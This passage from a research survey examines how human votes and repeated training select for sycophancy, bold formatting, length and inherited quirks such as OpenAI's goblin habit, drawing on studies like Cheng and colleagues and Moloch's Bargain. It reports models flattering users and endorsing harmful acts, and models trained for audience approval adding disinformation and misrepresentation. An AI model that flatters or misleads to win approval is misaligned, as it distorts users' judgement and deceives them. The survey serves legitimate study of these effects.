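Preferred answers were more validating and less direct in both comparisons. The differences were statistically significant but small, and because they are pooled, they may partly reflect which models wrote the answers or how long the answers were. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether a reward model would amplify these weak preferences, as Singhal and colleagues had found reward models did with length.

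Only some of the advice data came from LMSYS, the group that founded Arena. An earlier version of the work, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), took 359 of its 1,404 advice questions, about a quarter, from an LMSYS dataset and most of the rest from a collection called PRISM. The result therefore describes preference data in general better than it describes Arena's votes.

Models accept the user's framing much more often than people do, yet raters did not favour answers that did so, so rater preference alone does not easily explain the difference. Models may have learned to accept framing from examples that answer the question as asked. When two answers share the same assumption, raters cannot reward either for challenging it.

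A training experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They used direct preference optimisation on Llama 3 8B, with pairs that rewarded validation only where people had offered it. On advice questions, the model's validation score fell from 59 points above the human rate to 12 points below. Similar training on framing barely changed the framing score, which went from 30 points to 32. Preference data can evidently change how often a model validates its users, but some other kinds of sycophancy are much harder to change.

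### How people respond to an agreeable assistant

Most of these studies score a model's answers without asking users what they think of them. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticised the field for this, because flattery depends on how a person perceives it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) has since provided some of the missing evidence.

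They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general advice questions, the models did so 48% more often than people did. They endorsed the user's actions in 51% of Reddit disputes where the forum had blamed the user, and in 47% of cases where the user described a harmful act, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects of sycophancy. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight turns. One version of the model was sycophantic, endorsing users about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the other was not.

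Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the sycophantic model's competence and integrity more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they were rewarding agreement without recognising it.

After discussing a real conflict with the sycophantic model, people felt about 25% more in the right than those who had used the other model, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger for imagined disputes, at up to 62% and 28%.

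One of the experiments tested agreement separately from warmth. Some of its 804 participants read replies in a friendly, human-like tone, and others read replies in a neutral, machine-like one. Tone had no significant overall effect on how they rated the reply, whether they would return or how right they felt, but agreement affected all three. This distinction matters for interpreting Arena's data, where Chen and colleagues found a small advantage for cheerful answers but could not tell deserved praise from undeserved praise. A developer could in principle keep the warmth while reducing the agreement, but the experiment suggests that the developer would lose some user approval.

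These experiments differ from a leaderboard vote in several ways. Each participant rated one kind of answer, while an Arena voter sees two together and may notice that one is flattering. Cheng and colleagues also compared approval only with disapproval, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, and two commercial models rarely differ that sharply. Participants also said they would return, which is weaker evidence than seeing them do it. Votes between competing answers, such as those behind the HUMAINE leaderboard, are a better way to measure how much voters reward sycophancy.

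### Users who missed GPT-4o

OpenAI's experience in April 2025 gave it good reasons to make ChatGPT less eager to please, but some users wanted the old manner back. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when GPT-5 replaced it as the default in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after strong protests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The April version had been gone for months by then, so these users were not asking for its return. OpenAI (2026) said that some wanted more time to move their creative work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

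OpenAI said these users' complaints had "directly shaped" the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, had a warmer tone, and users could choose presets such as Friendly, Professional and Candid, or adjust its warmth, conciseness and use of emoji, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.1, aiming for ‘smarter, warmer’ conversations*. OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026.

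In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. The percentage probably understates the model's appeal, because users who didn't pay could not choose it. One admirer wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". TechRadar reported renewed anger at the decision. The group was small, but its members had paid for the product and complained in public, which a company may notice more than the mild satisfaction of everyone else.

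But OpenAI did not keep making ChatGPT warmer. In its notes for 10 February 2026, the company said it was aiming for a more "measured and grounded" tone in GPT-5.2 Instant. In March it released GPT-5.3 Instant, attributing the change directly to user feedback. 9to5Mac described the release as an attempt to fix a "cringe" tone. Later that month, OpenAI reduced the model's use of teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". In May, GPT-5.5 Instant brought shorter answers with less unnecessary formatting and fewer emoji and follow-up questions, while keeping ChatGPT's personality, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026). A second update that month cut down on long answers and bullet points.

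User feedback therefore pushed ChatGPT's style in different directions within a few months. People may enjoy a warm reply when they rate it but tire of that warmth when they read it every day. The users who complain about coldness may also be different people from those who complain about gushing. A thumbs-up on one answer can't show whether either explanation is right, and neither can an Arena vote, which usually follows a single exchange with each model.

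## 2025–2026: experiments on competition, and a habit that spread between models

Meta and OpenAI each changed several things at once in 2025 and published only part of what they knew, so neither case isolates the effect of people's approval. Experiments can come closer to isolating it. In one, researchers trained models on the choices of a simulated audience, and in another they used a simulated market to choose which AI agents to copy. Both experiments changed traits the researchers had not deliberately rewarded. OpenAI has also investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins, and traced the habit from one generation of models to the next.

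### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to compete for approval. The bargain of the title is competitive success at the cost of honesty or safety. There were three settings:

- In sales, the model wrote a pitch from an Amazon product description.
- In elections, it wrote a short campaign speech from a candidate's biography.
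- On social media, it wrote a post about a news article.

In every case, the model had instructions to stay faithful to the source. It wrote two messages for each item, and 20 simulated people read both, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played all 20 from short character descriptions, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the message that most of the audience chose and discards the other. Text feedback adds to this by training the model to predict what each of the 20 people thought of the two messages. Neither method needs a reward model.

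With text feedback, Llama's new sales pitches beat those of the untrained model 55.9% of the time, its speeches 54.9% and its posts 52.4%. Qwen gained most on social media, where it won 57.5%, and hardly at all in sales, where it won 50.5%. GPT-4o then checked 1,024 messages in each setting for problems, before and after training:

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
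|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from "at least 78" to 80. The simulated audience saw only the two messages and had no source to check them against, so an invented detail could make a message more vivid without counting against it. An Arena voter who doesn't look anything up judges responses under much the same conditions.

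The increases sound larger as percentages of the starting rate. El and Zou report that Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, from 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Their summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. Llama gained 6.3 points with one method, which raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%, and 5.9 points with the other, which raised it by 14.0%.

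"Disinformation" is also a broad label. GPT-4o applied it to any number or quantitative claim missing from the source, so a correct statistic that the model remembered would count.

A model playing 20 simulated voters might prefer writing that resembles its own, and El and Zou acknowledge that text feedback may teach a model to match that style. They therefore showed people 49 pairs of sales messages, one written by Llama before training and one after. In 925 choices, 38 people picked the trained version 56.2% of the time, very close to its result with the simulated audience. This supports the simulation's estimate of what sells, but it is weaker evidence about deception, because participants chose the description that made them more likely to buy and did not judge its accuracy.

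When El and Zou replaced the film characters with random combinations of age, sex, education, income and place of residence, the models again became more persuasive. Misrepresentation rose by an average of 18% and populist language by 19%. But disinformation in the election speeches did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. Evidently, the audience affects which side effects appear.

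The comparison with untrained models also leaves some doubt, because training a model on its own messages could change how it writes even if nobody had chosen among them. Under rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's win rate in sales rose by less than a tenth of a point, yet its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Comparing against a model trained on messages chosen at random, as Guo and colleagues did with their random filter, would have shown how much of the change came from the audience's choices.

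In Lewontin's terms, the messages varied, the audience's choices determined which ones the model learned from, and later messages inherited some of the chosen messages' appeal. The experiment is therefore good evidence that approval can select for persuasive writing in one round of training, but weaker evidence about each side effect. El and Zou did not report the effect on length or headings.

### What many rounds would do

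Developers train new models repeatedly, so a small advantage could build up. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people pick their favourites from a model's outputs, the next model learns only from those picks, and the cycle repeats. It assumes that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

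The simplest case has two kinds of answer, formatted and plain, and people choose between two at a time. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that are formatted, and *q* the chance that a formatted answer beats a plain one. The chosen answer is formatted if both were, which happens with probability p², or if only one was and it won, which has probability 2p(1 − p)q. Adding these gives:

new share = p + p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

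Suppose half of the answers are formatted, and formatted answers win 57% of comparisons with plain ones, an advantage worth about 50 points on Arena's scale. After one round, 53.5% of answers are formatted, a change a user would hardly notice. After ten rounds, 81% are formatted. Change is fastest when the two kinds are equally common, because p(1 − p) is largest then, and it slows as plain answers become rare.

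Ferbach and colleagues proved the general version. Each round raises the average reward by at least an amount proportional to the reward's variance, and that variance eventually disappears, leaving only the kinds of output that people like best. The proof assumes that each new model reproduces the chosen outputs perfectly. The accompanying experiments used artificial data and small images, not chatbots.

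Mixing in other data slows the process or stops it early. In the example, if a tenth of each round's training data comes from a fixed collection in which half of the answers are formatted, the share of formatted answers settles at about 74%. If the fixed collection supplies half of the data, the share never exceeds 53.5%. So the same taste among users could change one company's assistant a lot and another's very little, depending on how much old or human-written material each company keeps in its training data.

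Developers also make their own choices before users see anything. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) added this step and tested it on sentence length, using GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. In each round, a simulated developer kept 1,000 sentences close to its preferred length. The model trained on them and wrote 2,000 more, and a simulated public kept 1,000 of those.

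When the developer and the public both wanted four-word sentences, the average length reached four words within ten rounds. When the developer wanted shorter sentences than the public did, the average first moved to the developer's range, then rose slightly as the public chose the longer sentences that were left. Falahati and colleagues proved that if the two sides want entirely different things, the public can choose only within the limits set by the developer's preferences. Four-word sentences are very different from a chatbot's answers, and both preferences were programmed in. But real developers also choose first, since Arena's voters can choose only among the variants that a company was willing to build.

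### A market that charged for words

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues built a small population of AI agents in which they could observe inheritance directly (*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, 2026). Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In every round they had to solve the same kind of problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), which is hard to do without writing down the steps.

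Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. There were two markets:

- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and tokens were free.
- In the token market, each token the agent wrote cost 1 unit and wrong answers were free.

An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude write a variation of that agent's prompt. Nobody told the agents about the payments or gave them feedback, so they could not plan around the rules. At first the average agent in the token market wrote 309 tokens and lost 209 units a round, which would bankrupt it in the fifth round. It had to write no more than 100 tokens to break even.

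Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition without payments. Two randomly chosen agents left in each round, and Claude made their replacements by rewriting the prompts of other randomly chosen agents. The prompts still varied and still descended from earlier ones, but success had no effect on which ones survived. The averages over ten runs of each condition were:

| Condition | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round |
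|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 312 | 443 | 37% | 94% |
| Token market | 309 | 160 | 37% | 10% |
| Neutral | 310 | 383 | 38% | 67% |

In the token market, accuracy collapsed even though the market neither rewarded nor penalized it. Prompts with instructions to answer without working through the problem spread because they used few tokens, and agents given them usually got the answer wrong. By the end, prompts in this market contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory", while those in the accuracy market contained instructions to work step by step. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82. Accuracy was thus a correlated trait in the token market, and Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic partly because they expected this link.

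The neutral condition is the most relevant to long answers. Copying alone raised the average length from 310 to 383 tokens, and accuracy also rose. With only ten runs, neither change was statistically significant, but both were toward more elaborate work. Claude may tend to add instructions when asked to vary a prompt, which would be an attraction of the kind Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber described.

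Answers in the accuracy market grew by 131 tokens, but their final average of 443 was not reliably different from the neutral condition's 383. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore left the rise in length unexplained, though they attributed the rise in accuracy to selection. The neutral figure may exaggerate the effect of rewriting, because that condition replaced two agents a round while the accuracy market replaced only 0.74 on average. Even so, without the neutral condition, a researcher would probably have credited the market with the longer answers. Studies of real assistants rarely include anything like a neutral condition.

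Chance also ended many family lines. In the neutral runs, where no founding agent had an advantage, an average of only 6.7 of the 20 founders still had descendants after 25 rounds. Selection was far harsher in the token market, where the whole final population descended from one agent in eight of the ten runs.

Pilgrim and colleagues controlled variation, inheritance and survival, so they could show all three conditions for selection working together, and could remove the advantage of success to see what remained. Their agents inherited rewritten prompts, which anyone can read, whereas the habits a company passes on when it trains a new model are less visible. A market in which agents go bankrupt over arithmetic is also a poor imitation of a leaderboard. The token market is more realistic in one respect, because companies pay to generate every token. This gives them a reason to shorten answers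 whatever voters prefer, and cutting the wrong words could make an assistant less accurate.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

Many influences can lead a model to use headings or bullet points, so it is difficult to trace either habit to a source. The use of an unusual word such as "goblin" is easier to trace. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first looked into the word after launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not consider this alarming at the time.

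Goblin mentions increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. The system prompt for "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor who enjoyed the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as elsewhere in ChatGPT.

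The prompt didn't mention goblins, so OpenAI searched the training process. It compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and checked how each reward signal had scored them. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly rewarded creature metaphors. The comparison can't show whether the signal rewarded the words themselves or a playful manner that often included them, but either way the training made mentions of goblins more common.

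OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt. But as mentions of goblins became more frequent in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the prompt. The same network produces both kinds of answer, so training that changes one can change the other. A style that a company trains into a model to please one audience may therefore also appear in answers to other people.

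The habit could also pass through the data. OpenAI described a loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain goblins.
3. The model produces more goblins in later training answers.
4. OpenAI uses some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate good answers.
5. The model trained on them mentions goblins even more readily.

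The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further searches found that the model had used raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons in the same way, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. OpenAI also removed the reward signal responsible and filtered creature words out of its training data, but it had already begun training GPT-5.5 by then. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even when Nerdy responses were excluded. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

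As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins, gremlins, "racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant (Engadget, *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, 2026). The instruction hides the habit without removing it from the model. OpenAI also published a way for users to switch the instruction off.

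The goblin habit is the best-documented case of a commercial assistant inheriting a style trait. It persisted after the personality that had encouraged it was gone, and OpenAI found goblin-filled examples in the training data that could plausibly have passed it on. It is less certain how much those examples contributed, because GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had identified the faulty reward signal, which may have acted on the new model directly. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have had to train copies of the model with and without those examples, and it has not reported doing so.

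The reward signal came from OpenAI's own attempt to create a personality, not from a leaderboard. OpenAI did not say that users had voted for goblins or that it chose a release because of them. The case does show a route by which later models inherit a habit, which is the second kind of evidence needed to support a claim of selection. If a reward for pleasing answers had favoured bold headings instead, the same reuse of answers could have passed them on to later models, and they would have attracted much less suspicion than mentions of goblins.

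### Reused and published text

OpenAI's loop is one of several ways models learn from other models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists others. Developers generate large amounts of artificial training text, refine models on the models' own answers, and train open models on data from more finished versions. They also collect, sometimes unknowingly, web pages that chatbots helped to write.

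To see how long a habit can last in such a chain, Vo and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to name the owl whenever it was asked to choose an animal. They then had it continue thousands of number sequences, discarded every reply that contained a word, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers. That copy produced numbers for the next, and so on for ten generations. They repeated the chain three times.

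The first model named an owl in every test answer. The next generation, which had been given only numbers, did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never did in 300 attempts. After the first step, each generation's rate was on average about 90% of the previous one's. Two of the three chains began with models that Vo and colleagues had picked because many of their replies passed the filter, so the habit could fade faster in other chains. No step in the process favoured owls, so this is a clear example of inheritance without selection for the trait. It also shows that an unrewarded habit may take a long time to disappear, and that a developer who deletes mentions of goblins from a dataset may not remove all the data that passes on the habit.

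A developer could also miss the habit by testing only without the usual system prompt. When Vo and colleagues tested the tenth generation that way, it never mentioned an owl, yet measurements inside the network still found a shift toward the owl-trained models. Earlier experiments found that this kind of spread usually requires the two models to share a starting point or behave very similarly, so it is more likely to carry habits between one company's models than between rivals' models. Any model, however, can learn a visible feature such as headings from text that is full of them.

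Published text is a less direct route, and it can reflect people's preferences even when nobody has voted. Ferbach and colleagues give an example from image generation. Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and users ask for a larger version of one they like. JourneyDB, a public dataset for training image models, is made of these enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from users' choices.

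People also select among chatbot conversations when they post them online. They are likely to share the funny, alarming or unusually impressive ones, which others then write about. Because developers collect web text, a persona or turn of phrase that attracts attention can reach later models more often than one that nobody remarks on. This process favors what people talk about, whereas voting favors what they prefer. Even posts that mock a chatbot's mention of goblins add more mentions of goblins to the web. Bulleted lists are too ordinary to attract such attention, but they may spread because people paste so many chatbot answers into web pages.

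The argument is plausible, but it is hard to say how strong the effect is. The web also contains an enormous amount of human writing, and companies filter the text they collect. They then tune their models, which can override habits learned earlier. A style would have to persist through all of this for published text to select for it.

People's tastes may change along the way. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, extended the analysis by Ferbach and colleagues to users who gradually come to like what they see. In each round, the users' preferences move part of the way towards the model's average output:

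new preference = (1 − β) × old preference + β × average output

Here β is the speed at which people adapt, between 0 and 1. If each model learns only from users' choices, any style with a large enough head start takes over completely. Users come to prefer it too, so anyone who surveyed them then would wrongly conclude that their tastes had caused its success. Wei and colleagues proved that this lock-in does not happen if enough of the training data comes from a fixed outside source, and that the system then reaches the same balance wherever it starts. They tested the theory on small image models and GPT-2, so the tests don't show how much human writing it would take to keep a commercial assistant's style from locking in.

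## 2026: what voters reward now

The experiments on repeated training start from a preference that researchers programmed in or assumed, and how fast a style spreads depends on how strong that preference is. Two large collections of votes from 2026 show what real people prefer. The French government runs one, an arena where volunteers vote, mostly in French. The other comes from Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, here in Britain and the United States. Style was linked to winning in both, but longer answers did better in the French arena and slightly worse in Prolific's votes.

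### Bold text and length on Compar:IA

The French arena, Compar:IA, opened in October 2024 to collect preference data in French, which is scarce. Visitors need no account. By February 2026 they had sent more than 600,000 prompts, about 89% of them in French, and cast over 250,000 votes (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). Schools and universities use the site widely, and science and education are the most common subjects.

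In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive French-language votes on 116 models. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA. The researchers reconstructed the text each voter had seen, because 11% of the conversations continued after the vote. They measured formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety. They calculated variety as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, which hardly depends on the length of the answer.

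They then added the feature differences between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry model, much as Arena does for style control. The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rise when it is one standard deviation higher than the other answer on a feature. Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With all features |
|---|---|---|---|
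| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

Answers with a lot of bold text also tend to be long and to have headers and lists, so bold looks most valuable when it is the only feature in the regression. The last column uses about 10,000 fewer votes, but this hardly matters, because the estimate with formatting alone was 20.4% on those same votes.

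Between two otherwise equal models, a 19% increase in the odds of winning is worth about 30 points on Arena's scale and raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. An 11% increase is worth about 18 points and raises the chance to about 53%. The regression has to divide a shared advantage among features that usually occur together, so neither figure is an exact measure of the effect of bold text.

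The 8.3% for length, about 14 points, is just as uncertain. The full regression also includes the simple ratio of different words to total words. That ratio falls automatically as an answer gets longer, so the regression may attribute some of length's effect to it. Length also mattered much more among shorter answers, where one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6%, compared with 6.3% among longer ones.

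In 2024 LMSYS found that length mattered far more than formatting. The sizes of its coefficients can't be compared with those in the French study, because LMSYS measured length as a proportional difference and Zilinskas and colleagues used the raw difference. The French result may therefore not be the reversal it appears to be.

Vocabulary variety had the largest positive estimate. Greater variety may partly reflect precise terms that suit the subject, but the estimate was still 13.3% when the researchers left out capitalised words as a rough way to exclude names.

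The value of formatting also depended on the task. Bold raised an answer's odds of winning by 38.9% in requests for advice and 34.7% in summaries, but showed no clear benefit in translation. Code blocks helped in coding requests but hurt in other writing. These figures are rough because the researchers sorted prompts by keyword and left about a third unclassified, but they suggest that voters respond partly to whether formatting is useful.

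### Less effect in longer conversations

Bold text raised a response's odds of winning much less when the voter had sent more than one message. In the regression with formatting alone, the increase was 30.1% after one message and 7.4% after more. With all features included, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The estimate for vocabulary variety changed little, from 16.2% to 13.7%.

Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text and headings help voters find the main points when they have little else to judge by. As a conversation continues, voters also see whether each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. But people choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or have received different answers from those who stop. A randomised trial of bold text in short and long conversations could test the explanation.

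Most votes come from short conversations, where bold appears to help most. About 89% of the Compar:IA votes in this comparison followed a single user message. In mid-2025, LMArena classed only about 18% of Arena prompts as part of multi-turn conversations.

### Adjusted rankings and tests of ability

Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rose 43 places, and its gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48. Compar:IA's public leaderboard has its own style control. When Zilinskas and colleagues switched it on in July 2026, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th to first and Mistral Medium fell from second to 28th.

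The new order looked more plausible to anyone who expected GPT-5.3 to lead based on other evaluations. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with seven ability tests that don't use votes. The widest comparison, with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model ability, covered 38 of the models. The index's rank correlation with the raw ranking was 0.717, which fell to 0.703 after adjustment for formatting and 0.635 after all adjustments.

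Formatting control lowered the correlation on all seven tests, although every difference was small enough to be due to chance. The overlap was also limited, with as few as ten models on some tests, and the index did not cover GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium. If formatting were simply a distraction, removing its influence should have brought the ranking closer to ability, and there was no sign of that. Style control may therefore also be removing some real quality, though the result doesn't show that the raw ranking is better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

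### Flattery and substance in Prolific's votes

Prolific, by contrast, recruits voters for its HUMAINE leaderboard by age, ethnicity and political affiliation and pays them £9 an hour (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, 2026). All three researchers work for Prolific. Participants choose their own topic, and each message goes to two anonymous models at once. They must send at least three messages before judging, and the median conversation has six turns. A task usually takes about 15 minutes. An AI model flags careless messages and warns the people who send them, and Prolific removed less than 1.6% of participants for repeated warnings.

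Participants then compare the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity and trust, and choose an overall winner. They called a tie on trust 65% of the time, but an overall tie only 10% of the time. People evidently prefer one model overall even when they can't tell which is more trustworthy.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models, collected through June 2026 from 23,707 people. Prolific sells human data, so it has an interest in showing that its participants judge well. To find out what they reward, it had an AI model score the conversations on 14 features. "Substance" here means how fully the model achieved what the user wanted. The estimates come from 49,383 of the votes, and each odds ratio is for a difference of one standard deviation:

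| Feature | Pooled odds ratio | Within-model odds ratio | Chance of winning between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

The last column converts the within-model figure. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, so longer answers did slightly worse than shorter ones.

The pooled figure can mislead because it ignores which model wrote each answer. Suppose model X beats model Y 60% of the time, regardless of how much either flatters the user, and X gives the more flattering answer in 80 of 100 battles. The more flattering answer then wins 48 of those 80 battles and 8 of the other 20, for a total of 56. Flattery appears to help even though it changed no votes. The within-model estimate avoids this mistake.

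In HUMAINE, the odds ratio was 1.33 when pooled across models and 1.12 within models, so about 40% of the pooled effect remained on the logarithmic scale that regressions use (0.113 of 0.285). Prolific attributes the other 60% to weak models that happened to be sycophantic. This is puzzling, because weak models lose more often and would normally pull the pooled figure down. A pooled figure above the within-model one usually means that the more flattering models were also more popular, yet Prolific also reports that models that rely on flattery rank near the bottom. Outsiders can't easily resolve the discrepancy because Prolific does not release the conversations.

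Sycophancy scores barely correlated with substance, and the reward for sycophancy stayed the same when Prolific controlled for substance. People also slightly favoured confidence over calibration, with an odds ratio of 0.91 for answers whose confidence matched the evidence. Models that reason at length before answering wrote helpful and complete answers but ranked in the bottom half. Prolific suggests that people found them too clinical.

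All of this depends on how well one AI model can judge another. Petrova and colleagues' published scoring instructions allowed the judge to use signs of success or frustration in the user's messages. Substance scores based on such signs would partly measure how pleased the user was, which would make substance look like a better predictor of votes than it is. In a separate test, Prolific asked a model to explain people's choices and turned its explanations into new features. Those features made predictions worse when a model scored them without knowing who had won, so a model's convincing account of why someone voted can evidently be wrong.

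There is less evidence that voters reward flattery on Arena itself. Liu (2026) analysed about 98,000 Arena votes from 2025 and found that a sycophancy score did not predict the winner. But Liu used simple text features rather than the meaning of the answers, so the analysis could easily miss praise that a reader would notice, or count deserved praise as flattery.

### How a reward model could learn the larger figure

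A reward model scores answers from their text alone, so it can't adjust for which model wrote them. If the more popular models also flatter more, flattery helps predict which answer came from the better model.

Some of the qualities that make those answers good, such as factual accuracy, are hard for a reward model to detect from text. To the extent that it misses them, it may attribute their effect to flattery and learn something close to the pooled figure. It would then add about 0.285 to the score for each standard deviation of flattery, instead of 0.113.

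This also makes it easier to replace substance with flattery. An answer with one standard deviation less substance needs about 2.2 standard deviations more flattery to get the same score by the within-model figures, but only 1.4 by the pooled figures. An assistant trained on that score could gain more by flattering people than by solving a difficult problem.

Prolific bases this argument on the vote data and does not report training a reward model to test it. The size of the problem would also depend on how a developer collects comparisons. If both answers in every pair come from the same model, differences in strength between models can't inflate the value of flattery, but people's own taste for it would remain.

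If every company's assistant became equally more flattering, their relative ratings would stay the same, so a leaderboard would not show the change.

### A ranking by "taste", and the trend so far

Prolific calls a result a "taste win" when the more effective answer wins without being longer or more flattering, and a "cheap win" when the less effective answer wins while being longer or more flattering. Taste wins were 2.49 times as common as cheap wins, but most votes seem to have been neither. In mid-2025 taste wins led by about ten percentage points, which at a ratio of 2.49 would make them roughly 17% of votes and cheap wins 7%.

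Prolific also built an experimental "taste board", which ranks models after removing the estimated influence of sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence. It correlates at 0.99 with the ordinary ranking. The top four models kept their places, while Claude Opus 4.7 rose from ninth to sixth and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth to tenth. Surface appeal therefore has little effect on which model leads. It could still have a harmful effect in training, because a small reward can change every model without changing their order.

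So far, Prolific has not found a steady rise in flattery from one generation of models to the next. In one of the most direct tests of this, the correlation between sycophancy and order of release across the 51 models was only about 0.01. User approval may still be selecting for flattery, with developers removing it about as fast. Prolific reports that one unnamed company took its main model from among the most sycophantic to roughly neutral in a single generation. Anthropic's newer Claude models dropped much of their padding and gained more than ten places.

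But surface appeal is deciding more votes. The lead of taste wins over wins based on surface appeal shrank from about ten percentage points in mid-2025 to about six in 2026, and the share of contests decided by surface appeal rose from 6.6% towards 9%. Prolific attributes this to models becoming closer in quality, so that more votes depend on small differences in manner. If that continues, developers could gain more from flattery even if people don't come to like it more.

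### Why the two collections disagree about length

Two other large collections help test possible explanations. Arena's votes come from unpaid visitors. So do those on Scale AI's leaderboard, whose contributors see free access to expensive models as a perk, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

| | Compar:IA | Arena | Scale AI | HUMAINE |
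|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Unpaid | Unpaid | Unpaid | Paid |
| Language or country | 89% French | Just over half English | 65% English | UK and US |
| Typical conversation | One user message | One user message | Comparison during an ongoing chat | Six turns |
| Longer answers | Win more | Win more | Win more | Win slightly less |

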